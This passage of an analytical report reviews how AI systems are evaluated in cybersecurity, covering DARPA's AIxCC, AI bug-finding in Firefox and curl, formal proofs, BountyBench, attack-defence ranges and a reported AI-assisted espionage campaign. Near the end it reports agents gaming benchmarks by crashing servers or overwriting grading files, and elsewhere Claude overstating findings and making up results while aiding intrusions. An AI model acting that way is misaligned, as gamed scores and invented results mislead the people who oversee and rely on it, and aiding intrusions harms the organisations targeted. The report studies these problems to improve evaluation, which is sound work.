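A team earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch. It could also earn points for judging other tools' warnings and for correctly linking its findings about the same flaw. Late submissions earned less. The organisers ran each patch against the triggering inputs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail.

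According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68% of the 63). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. At one point the text calls 68% the share of identified flaws that teams patched, but 43 of 54 is 80%.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. The maintainers (the people who look after a program) had found and fixed one of the 18 in parallel. Teams supplied patches for 11 real flaws, all in Java, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* slides.

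DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of about $152 per task. The slides define this as the cost of one successful submission of any kind, including a correct verdict on someone else's warning, so it is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they patched. This overstates the cost for a single system, because seven teams often worked on the same flaw, but it also leaves out two years of the teams' labour.

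In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Better systems explain only part of the improvement. The semifinal accepted patches only for flaws that a team had found itself, and it ran the systems under much tighter technical restrictions.

The ranking is also a weaker measure of skill than it seems. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori. Zhang and colleagues found that Atlanta gained most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems stopped working partway through the final. Another team's patch score was low because of a bug in the code that submitted patches. Many of the paper's authors work at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta, but their explanation makes the team's win less impressive.

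Zhang and colleagues also ran simple tools on the same flaws. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 (30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java). Claude Code, a general coding agent, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and produced valid patches for 33 when given an input that triggered each flaw. The researchers concluded that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The final is therefore a useful baseline for automated repair in 2025, but it probably understates what even that year's models could do.

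### Firefox

The strongest results of 2026 come from software in daily use. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, had earlier tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 as code auditors, but they raised too many false alarms for wide use. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the later improvement to better models and to software Mozilla built that lets a model write and run a test case for each suspected flaw. Engineers don't receive suspected flaws that the model cannot reproduce.

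Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of those 423, all fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 internally, about two thirds of them with the same system. Models therefore found roughly 345 in total, not counting any that outsiders found with AI. Two of the bugs Mozilla has publicly described were 15 and 20 years old.

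Part of the jump must come from a backlog, because the models were searching code that had built up over decades. Precision also can't be calculated from a monthly count, because Mozilla didn't publish how many reports its engineers rejected.

Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases a high rating on symptoms such as a memory error and generally doesn't try to write an exploit, so the rating doesn't show that a bug can be used to attack Firefox users. Many of the reports about escaping Firefox's sandbox also assumed that the attacker had already taken over the part of the browser inside it.

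Security researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, template objects from which other objects in JavaScript inherit their behaviour. Mozilla responded by making the prototypes in the browser's privileged part unchangeable by default. Its logs also showed that the models tried this route many times and failed each time. This is better evidence than a test with old attacks, because the models were free to try something else, but it can't rule out a cleverer attempt.

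Every repair still needed an engineer's attention, and more than 100 people contributed code.

### False reports and real flaws in curl

The curl project kept better records of reports that turned out to be wrong. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published counts since AI tools began to examine the code. In *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, he wrote that his team had gone through 809 possible issues from two tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and that about 15% were real problems. The team had to read almost 700 reports that led to no repairs to find the roughly 120 that did.

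Outside reports were worse. During 2025 and early 2026, curl received so many plausible but worthless AI-written reports that it ended its bug bounty, which paid for reports, on 1 February 2026. By April the reports had improved. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that almost every report now involved AI, that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as large a share as before AI tools became common.

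The project also received several organised reviews. Stenberg described one by Mythos in a set of blog posts that includes *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). His *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* describes a week's work by an engineer from Trail of Bits, who presumably used OpenAI's models. In November, a free scanning service from Anthropic sent 45 reports at once.

| Review | Reported issues | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Rest |
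|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 ordinary bug, 3 false alarms |
| Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 by mid-June | Not broken down |
| Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 | 36 ordinary bugs, 4 false alarms |

The scanner's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real bug counts. The model was good at noticing bugs but poor at judging whether they mattered for security. The 11% also depends on curl's threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which curl had recently raised. The 15% of October 2025 and the 15–16% of April 2026 are not comparable, because the earlier figure includes ordinary bugs.

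Stenberg concluded from the Mythos review that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He had reason for doubt, since Mythos found one minor vulnerability and about twenty other bugs, while earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes. But as he acknowledged, those tools had already removed the easier bugs. The review was also a single scan that someone else ran for him, so it was weak evidence of the most the model could find.

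A later discovery supports that caution. In May, Stenberg noted that curl's most recent high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find another. A malicious server could use it to run code on a computer uploading a file, although the curl team thought a successful attack would be extremely difficult. If the flaw was already present in May, the first scan missed it.

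False reports also did less harm to teams in the competition than they do to maintainers. In DARPA's final, a team with only half its submissions correct lost about 6% of its score on that task, though the penalty was still enough to move Theori from second place to third. A maintainer who receives equal numbers of true and false reports may spend half the reading time on the false ones. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. A model's value to such a project depends on how much work each real repair takes, which a count of flaws found does not measure.

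### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification avoids the main weakness of tests, because a proof can cover every input at once. An expert states a property in precise logical language and writes a proof that the program has it, and a small, trusted proof checker checks each step. This used to take far too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

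Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had Claude write such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, and the proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

The researchers started from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary data to a library, and a fuzzer runs it millions of times in the hope of a crash. Claude instead had to prove that the test program could never fail. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such programs. For a test program *P*, the guarantee has this form:

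for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, *P*(*x*) exits normally in the model *M*.

"Exits normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The model *M* is a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor (a type of chip with an open design) running Linux. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs below 64 MB, so testing could not establish the same thing.

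Trying to prove that programs never crash also exposed flaws, because no such proof exists for a program that can crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

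Each part of the guarantee is also a limit:

- **The property:** A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers or skip a permission check. Even one that rejected every file would satisfy the property, so the proof alone cannot show that a patch preserved what the program is for.
- **The test program:** The proofs cover about two test programs per library. Another application may call functions that these never use, or call the same ones in a different order. The test programs also do one thing at a time, so the proofs don't cover errors that occur only when several parts of a program run at once.
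- **The model:** The proof concerns compiled code, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being free of bugs. But most computers and phones use other kinds of processor, and the same library compiled for one of those is a different file that needs its own proof.
- **The input bound:** An input of 64 MB or more could still cause a crash.
- **The version:** In some cases, Claude repaired the library before proving anything about it. Those proofs say nothing about the unrepaired copies that people already have.

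Two other projects in the autumn of 2026 went beyond some of these limits. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) announced a proof about a complete program on x86, the type of processor in most servers and many laptops. Leip believes it is the first published proof to cover the whole run of such a program on Linux. Experts guided the models, and x86 is harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V, so one x86 program does not yet show that the method works at the scale of 123 libraries.

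*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved a much stronger property of the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app, compiled for the 64-bit ARM processors that most phones use. The proofs establish, among other things, forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. They cover the library's code without changes to make it easier to verify.

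AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the Signal library, and nobody has to read them, because the proof checker Lean accepts only valid steps. But people have to trust about 26,000 other lines, which state the security properties and describe how the processor works. A mistake there could make a valid proof worthless, so a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked alone. People therefore review the specification instead of the code. The specification is 0.4% as long as the proof, but still as long as several books.

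### Deployment, detection and response

A repair protects only the people who install it. The curl team confirmed September's high-severity flaw within hours and hurried the next release, but this only shortened the release cycle from the usual eight weeks to six. Other companies then had to put the new version into their own products, and curl has an estimated 30 billion installations. Stenberg had warned in *High-Quality Chaos* that attackers could use the same tools to find the same flaws before projects repaired them, and that updating everyone would probably take longer still.

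Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public. This lets more people help fix the flaws and check the fixes, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before the fix reaches users. Whether the change makes users safer depends on how much sooner fixes reach them, and counts of flaws found or fixed don't measure that.

The work in DARPA's final ended with patching, and neither the bug hunts nor the proofs required a model to notice an intruder. So none of these projects produced a success rate for detecting or removing an attacker that could be compared with the Astra models' perfect record on Zero Energy. Malware detection results are only a partial substitute, because those tests did not measure what an analyst would do with the alarms.

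Incident response is also harder to grade than repair. Disconnecting every computer would stop most intruders, but it would also stop the company's work, so a test has to count the damage from both the attack and the response. A controlled study could give analysts the same recorded intrusions, let a random half of the analysts use a language model, and measure how long they took, which compromised machines they missed and which healthy ones they shut down. This could show whether the model helps people work out what happened, but not whether they would have stopped the attacker, because a recorded attacker does not react when somebody disconnects a machine.

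## Evaluating attack and defence together

Most of the tests described so far set an attacker against defences that don't respond, or a defender against attacks chosen in advance. The argument for studying both sides together is that the same skill often helps both, each side responds to the other, and the harm depends on the difference between what the two can do.

### Three premises and their limits

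Finding flaws is the clearest example of a skill that attackers and defenders share, since a defender has to find a flaw before repairing it. UK AISI, which uses its ranges to measure attack skills, also spent two weeks using leading models to look for configuration errors in a test version of its own cloud platform, and fixed several real problems. *RvB* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent attacks a program and reports the vulnerability. A second agent then uses the report to repair the code, though a criminal could use the same report to break in.

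Attack and defence skills only partly overlap. A defender has to keep services running and seldom needs to hide, while an attacker often needs to hide and has less need to keep services running. Even skills on the same side don't always improve together. Irregular found GPT-6 Astra much better than its predecessor at exploiting flaws but hardly better at avoiding detection. A high attack score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would defend.

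The second premise is true of malware authors who disguise their programs and of defenders who retrain their detectors. But a side that is already getting what it wants has little reason to change. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) argues that flaws several years old still work well for opportunistic attackers, who won't do extra work unless something forces them to. Against such attackers, a fixed test may stay realistic for years. It stops being realistic when the old methods fail, so evaluators need to know whether and how quickly each side responds.

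If a model helps attackers find 100 flaws but helps defenders repair all 100 first, the attackers gain nothing. The third premise therefore seems obvious, but it is hard to apply because there is no single difference between attack and defence to measure. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Lohn works, likewise concludes that AI will help both sides in many ways. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the idea of an offence-defence balance is itself too simple.

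A hospital and a software company could use the same defensive model and face the same attackers, but the hospital would be at much greater risk if it took months to install patches. Any estimate of the difference therefore has to specify the attacker, the target and the period.

### BountyBench

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, tested attack and defence on the same software. They set up 25 real systems containing 40 known flaws, for which organisations had paid bug bounties of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw gave rise to three tasks:

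- **Detect:** The agent receives the code and has to find a flaw and write a working exploit for it, without any hint about where to look.
- **Exploit:** The agent receives details of one flaw and has to write an exploit that achieves a specified result.
- **Patch:** The agent receives details of one flaw and has to repair the code.

One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers. A user in one organisation could delete another organisation's project because the code never checked whether the user had permission. In Detect, an agent succeeded by logging in as a user in one organisation and deleting the other organisation's project. In Patch, an agent succeeded by adding a condition that the project must belong to the user's own organisation.

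The grading software runs each exploit on the flawed system and on a repaired copy. An exploit that works only on the flawed system must have used the flaw that the repair removed. This check can detect the use of flaws that never cause a crash, and it shows when an agent used a different flaw from the intended one. A patch passes if the known exploit no longer works and the system still passes its other tests.

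The table gives the results from 2025, when each agent had up to three attempts at each task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are coding tools. The custom agents could only type commands into a Linux computer.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch | Bounties, Detect | Bounties, Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | $3,720 | $14,152 |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% | $2,400 | $14,422 |
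| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% | $1,350 | $13,862 |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% | $1,025 | $11,285 |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% | $0 | $4,420 |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% | $125 | $4,318 |
| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% | $1,080 | $3,832 |
| Custom, o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% | $0 | $3,216 |

Leaked answers probably don't explain the few successes in Detect. Of the $9,700 in bounties that the agents earned there, $7,920 came from flaws made public after the model's training data ended.

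The dollar figures are harder to interpret than the percentages. Zhang and colleagues report that the agents completed $69,508 worth of Patch tasks, but this is the sum for all eight agents, so it counts some flaws several times. The best single agent repaired 36 of the 40 flaws, worth $14,422. It apparently failed to repair the most valuable one, since that flaw's $30,485 bounty is more than twice the agent's total. If so, it repaired 90% of the flaws but less than a third of their total value. A bounty also reflects what an organisation was willing to pay for a report or a repair, which may be very different from the damage an attack would do. The researchers did not estimate the harm from a successful exploit in dollars.

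All these models date from early 2025, and the Detect scores are probably the most out of date, since models found hundreds of previously unknown flaws in Firefox in 2026. Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index has newer attack results. In it, GPT-6 Astra joined Claude Mythos in reliably completing the network attack less than a week after the first release. By Sanabria's reading, three other models sometimes succeeded, including GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. The index measures only attack, so it cannot show whether defence has improved as quickly.

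### Why subtracting the scores does not work

Codex CLI with the model o3 scored 90% on Patch and 47.5% on Exploit, apparently a 42.5-point advantage for defence. The custom agent with o3 scored 35% on Patch and 37.5% on Exploit, a slight advantage for attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Codex CLI's tools for reading and editing files help with repairs but not necessarily with exploits. Codex CLI with o3 also refused to continue on safety grounds 14.1% of the time, compared with 0.37% for the custom agent, so its Exploit score may reflect refusals as well as ability.

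Patch and Exploit also give an agent information that neither attackers nor defenders would have about an unknown flaw. Both would first have to find it, and on Detect the same Codex agent succeeded only 12.5% of the time. A Detect success includes a working exploit, which an attacker could use at once, while a defender would still have to write, check and install a repair. In this test, the defender's overall success rate on unreported flaws therefore cannot exceed the attacker's, whatever the Patch score. Real defenders can also search the code before they release it, an advantage the test leaves out.

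Failure also costs the two sides different amounts. A failed exploit may cost an attacker only a little computing time, but a failed repair can leave a flaw open or break a service. Suppose a program has *n* flaws, a defender repairs each with probability *d*, and an attacker can exploit each remaining one with probability *a*. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker's chance of getting in is

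1 − [1 − (1 − *d*)*a*]ⁿ.

With the Codex agent's scores, *d* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.475, the chance is 39% for ten flaws and 91% for 50. If the defender instead repaired only 42.5% of the flaws and the attacker could not exploit any, the difference between the scores would still be 42.5 points, but the attacker would have no chance. The formula assumes that the attacker knows about every flaw, so it overstates the risk when flaws are hard to find. It still shows that the risk depends on how the two abilities combine and on the number of flaws, so the difference between the scores is not enough to measure it.

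### Which stages of an attack become cheaper

Evaluators can also compare attack and defence by cost. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to require a lot of time or expertise. They want evaluators to ask which expensive stages a model makes cheaper.

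The choice of stage matters because the stages of an attack account for different shares of its total cost. If one stage accounts for a share *s* of the total and AI divides that stage's cost by *k*, the new total is 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* times the old one. Dividing a stage's cost by ten cuts the total by 72% if the stage was 80% of the total, but by only 9% if it was 10%.

Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and reports on other incidents. They divided each attack into stages, from studying the target to achieving the attacker's goal, and used incident records and experts' estimates to identify the stages that take a lot of resources. They then selected 50 unpublished challenges that test the skills needed in those stages.

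Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and identification, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The team concluded that models of that time mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. Each attempt ended after 30 commands, so the scores may understate what the model could do.

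The stages of an attack that take the most resources have probably changed since then. Exploiting vulnerabilities was the model's weakest skill in 2025, but in 2026 it was the skill in which Astra improved most clearly on its predecessor. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a list of these stages evidently needs regular updating. The slow pace of human work also often limits what attackers can do, and AI could remove that constraint, according to the American think tank CNAS (2025).

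Rodriguez and colleagues recommend comparing a model's time on a task with that of people or ordinary tools, and combining such measures into a score for the change in cost. They did not fully carry out this proposal. Their published results are success rates, which show that a model can do some of the work but not how much money or time it saves.

They also propose rating a defence by how much it raises the cost of an AI-assisted attack. This would measure attack and defence in the same unit, as Apruzzese and colleagues had recommended for threat models. A full comparison would also need the defender's costs, because a defence that costs attackers an extra $1,000 may not be worthwhile if it costs each defender $1 million.

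### Accuracy and robustness

Making a detector harder to fool can also make it less accurate on files that nobody has disguised. Hoffman (2021) calls this the accuracy-robustness trade-off in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a CSET paper. A detector learns any pattern that improves its predictions, including patterns that an attacker can imitate. Training it to ignore those patterns makes it harder to fool, but also removes information that helped it classify undisguised files.

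SecSVM, the hardened version of Drebin, paid this price when it missed more unaltered malware than Drebin did.

Suppose one detector catches 99% of ordinary malware but no disguised malware, while a hardened one catches 90% of ordinary malware and 60% of disguised malware. The first catches more malware overall as long as less than about 13% of it is disguised, so a defender who sees little disguised malware might reasonably choose it. But once that detector is in wide use, attackers have more reason to disguise their malware, and the defender's choice could itself push the share above 13%. A test with a fixed mixture of malware would not show this effect.

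Hoffman adds that the trade-off hinders attackers less, because they often need a tool to work only once, while a defender needs one that works reliably. But an attacker usually has to get through several steps, so another defence may catch what one model misses. Microsoft's antivirus service, for example, combined other defences with three "monotonic" classifiers, which count only signs that a file is malicious. An attacker cannot fool these classifiers by adding harmless-looking features to a file, though other tricks might work.

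The trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not always large. DeepTrust withstood standard attacks far better than Drebin and caught at least as much ordinary malware. Defenders therefore have to measure the loss of accuracy for each detector.

### Test networks with active defenders

AI agents that defend a network face a similar choice between keeping attackers out and keeping services running. UK AISI's ranges have had no active defenders, but other researchers have put attacking and defending agents on the same network.

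In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 live 15-minute matches. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable computers. Each team had one agent to attack the other's computer and one to defend its own, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. Teams scored points for capturing flags and for keeping their services available.

| Outcome | Share of the 46 teams |
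|---|---|
| Attacker gained access to the other team's computer | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender also kept all services available | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept the attacker out | 15.2% |

Defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers by the simplest measure, but about half as often by the strictest. Defence has a much larger lead by a third measure, the share of computers that stayed free of intruders. That share was 72%, because attackers gained access to only 13 of the 46 computers. But some attackers may have failed for reasons unrelated to the defence.

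In eight of the 11 matches with a winner, neither team captured a flag, and the team with less downtime won. Defending agents often caused the downtime themselves by changing settings unrelated to the flaw.

Balassone and colleagues describe the results under the stricter definitions as near-parity. But there were only 46 teams, so the comparison between attackers and defenders who kept services running is compatible with anything from a 14-point lead for defence to a 22-point lead for attack. People also had to redirect the agents at times, so the matches did not measure fully independent work.

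*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) compared the same networks with and without defending agents. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had 60 minutes. Without a defender, it captured all six flags on a six-machine network and 20 of 30 flags on a 30-machine network. A defending agent on a single machine made little difference on the larger network, where the attacker still captured 18 to 21 flags. With a defender on every machine, or one defender in control of them all, the attacker captured no flags on either network.

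On the larger network, however, the successful defenders had blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A real company could hardly accept that, but they scored a complete success because the test measured only captured flags. The uptime rule in the earlier matches would have penalised the outage.

The defenders also had administrative passwords for the machines and full knowledge of the network. This is reasonable in principle, since real defenders should know their own network. In two more realistic exercises they started 30 minutes before the attacker, so those results measure preparation as well as response. Many of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used in both studies and has a commercial interest in showing that defending agents work.

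In one of the exercises, a smaller model, alias2-mini, noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did. But alias2-mini locked itself out of the network and did not replace passwords that the attacker could use. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Ranking the defenders only by time to first alarm would have put the worse one first. On the two simpler networks, the small model had defended as well as Opus 4.6, although it captured no flags when it played the attacker.

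Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that tests with active defenders will stay difficult because better models will improve both sides. If so, the scores will become harder to interpret over time. If attackers succeed half the time both this year and next year, either nothing has changed or both sides have improved equally. Testers could tell which by also running each new attacker against an old defender, and each new defender against an old attacker.

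Evaluations also need to measure what the defence disrupts. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a test network with simulated users, different attacker strategies and different network layouts. Five people with experience of analysing logs did the same task as the defending agents. Three faced one attacker strategy and two faced the other, so the group was too small to show how the agents compare with human defenders in general.

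### A real campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers using a model in a real operation. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

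According to Anthropic, Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, from studying targets to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The group relied mostly on standard tools rather than new malware. It apparently saved mainly on skilled labour, which fits DeepMind's argument about costs.

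Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made up results. For example, it listed login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The model dated from 2025, and later models have completed simulated attacks without human help.

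Anthropic could see how the group used Claude, which outside investigators could not, but it could not see the group's work elsewhere, including with other companies' models. The 80–90% figure is an estimate based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It concerns tactical work, so readers can infer little from it about how much the result depended on people's choice of targets. Anthropic writes that the case probably reflects how other leading models behave, but data from Claude alone cannot establish that. One detected campaign also cannot show how common such attacks are, because undetected campaigns are not counted.

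The published account also gives no success rate for the same group without AI, so it cannot show how much Claude improved the attackers' results. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises Lohn's view that the campaign suggests defence in depth, the strategy of placing several barriers in an attacker's way, is breaking down. The campaign shows an attacker working on many targets at once with little labour, but a handful of confirmed intrusions among about 30 targets is weak evidence that layered defences have already failed.

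### Publishing results that help both sides

Anthropic ended its account by arguing that models attackers can misuse in this way should still be released because defenders need the same abilities. The company sells Claude, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its investigators did use Claude to analyse the data from the campaign. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI for defence may also speed up attacks, and treats how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question.

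Evaluations can help both defenders and attackers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that measuring offensive ability properly is the first step towards better defence. But a detailed test of an attack may teach attackers something, and a detailed test of a defence shows them where it fails. Someone could also train a better attacker on a public set of automatically graded tasks.

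Zhang and colleagues published BountyBench's code and the records of its experiments. They argue that security experts can use attacking agents to test their own systems, that similar work was already public, that regulators need evidence, and that other researchers need to be able to repeat the experiments. The argument about similar work is reasonable for 40 flaws that were already public. It is less convincing as a general rule, because it could justify each new release in a long series even if the releases together helped attackers a great deal.

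DeepMind used challenges that are not public, which keeps the answers out of models' training data and away from attackers. However, outsiders cannot check whether the challenges measure what they are supposed to.

The risk depends on what evaluators publish, because a success rate helps an attacker very little but a working exploit for an unrepaired flaw could help a great deal. Evaluators could publish the scores, conditions and grading rules immediately, let a few trusted reviewers inspect the exploits and full records, and release those to everyone after most users have installed the repairs. For software as widespread as curl, installation could take a long time. The delay would also hold up defenders outside the review group, including smaller organisations that might need the details most.

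## What the cases have in common and what evaluation they call for

Seven areas of security research show a similar gap between what researchers measured and what people concluded, or might conclude, from it.

| Case | What researchers measured | What people inferred or might infer | What broke the inference or could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware and intrusion detectors | F1 scores on data divided at random | The detector will catch most new malware | Malware changed after training, and some detectors had learned which store an app came from |
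| Vulnerability classifiers | Verdicts on single functions | The model can find security flaws | Word counts scored nearly as well on two of three datasets, and the right verdict often depended on code the model never received |
| Studies of language models | Results for one model, often without its exact version | The results hold for other versions and other models | Versions under one name behaved differently, and some test data may have been in the training data |
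| Defences against evasion | The share of known attacks that a defence stops | The defence will stop real attackers | New attacks designed for the defence got through |
| Exploit writing | GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% on 41 published flaws | The model can exploit almost any flaw in V8 | It scored 39.0% on newer flaws, though under different rules |
| Simulated networks | 23 successes in 23 completed runs on Zero Energy | The Astra models can break into well-defended companies | The network had no security team, and a faulty router gave the models a foothold |
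| Defensive work | Flaws found, and patches that pass their tests | Users are safer | A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong, and it protects nobody until people install it |

Most of these scores were accurate. The mistakes came from using them to support claims about things nobody had measured, such as next year's malware or a network with people monitoring it.

### Errors that inflate scores and errors that lower them

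Leakage, spurious correlations, an unrealistic share of malware and a fixed list of old attacks make a model look better than it is. A tight token limit, an unsuitable prompt or missing tools make it look worse. Relying on results from an older, weaker model also underestimates what current models can do.

Inflated scores are the main problem in research on classifiers. Researchers usually train a classifier on one part of a dataset and test it on another, so any accident in how they collected the data appears in both parts and raises the score. A classifier also gives one quick verdict per item, which leaves less ability for testers to miss. But tests can also underrate a classifier. DeepTrust looked far weaker when testers altered its numerical input than when they altered real apps, and a model that judges isolated functions might do better if it saw the rest of the program.

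When agents are tested on attacking systems, scores that are too low are usually a bigger problem than scores that are too high. An agent that takes over a machine has shown that it can, but one that fails may only have run out of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised the limit on short security tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability then grew from roughly two hours of expert work to 14 hours. The higher limit also made the trend in task length about 60% steeper for models released over the past year, which shortens the doubling time by about 38% (1 − 1/1.6).

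Agents can also score by cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a search of old test records at CAISI. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known flaws in web applications, at least 4.8% of the records contained a success that came from cheating. Typically the agent had overloaded and crashed the server instead of using the intended flaw. On two other benchmarks the figure was about 0.3%. These are minimum figures, but they are small compared with the effect of the token limit.

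Agents' repair scores, by contrast, are more likely to be too high, because tests can miss a bad patch. Comparing an agent's attack score with its repair score may therefore mean comparing an underestimate with an overestimate.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that one benchmark can both overstate and understate what models can do. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train a model on, which can inflate its score. But an agent that could do the task may fail because a CAPTCHA blocks it, which lowers the score. These errors may differ in size, so they need not cancel out.

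### Reviews of benchmark validity

These weaknesses are also common outside security. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

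Many benchmarks used whatever material was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how the model handles larger numbers. Researchers who collect functions from old security fixes also choose them partly for convenience.

The review measured how often papers left something out, but not how wrong their scores were. Most papers had only one main reviewer. For the 46 that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The search did not include security conferences, so the percentages may differ for papers published there.

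*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of errors in tests of agents. It set two conditions: an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should report a success if and only if the agent has solved the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven broke the first condition, seven broke the second, and all ten had shortcomings in how their developers reported results.

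One of the ten, τ-bench, includes a set of airline customer-service tasks. In 38% of them the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow it, and the agent passes if it leaves the booking unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, while one based on GPT-4o scored 35%. On SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the files that checked its work. In OSWorld, by contrast, 13 of 46 web-browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points.

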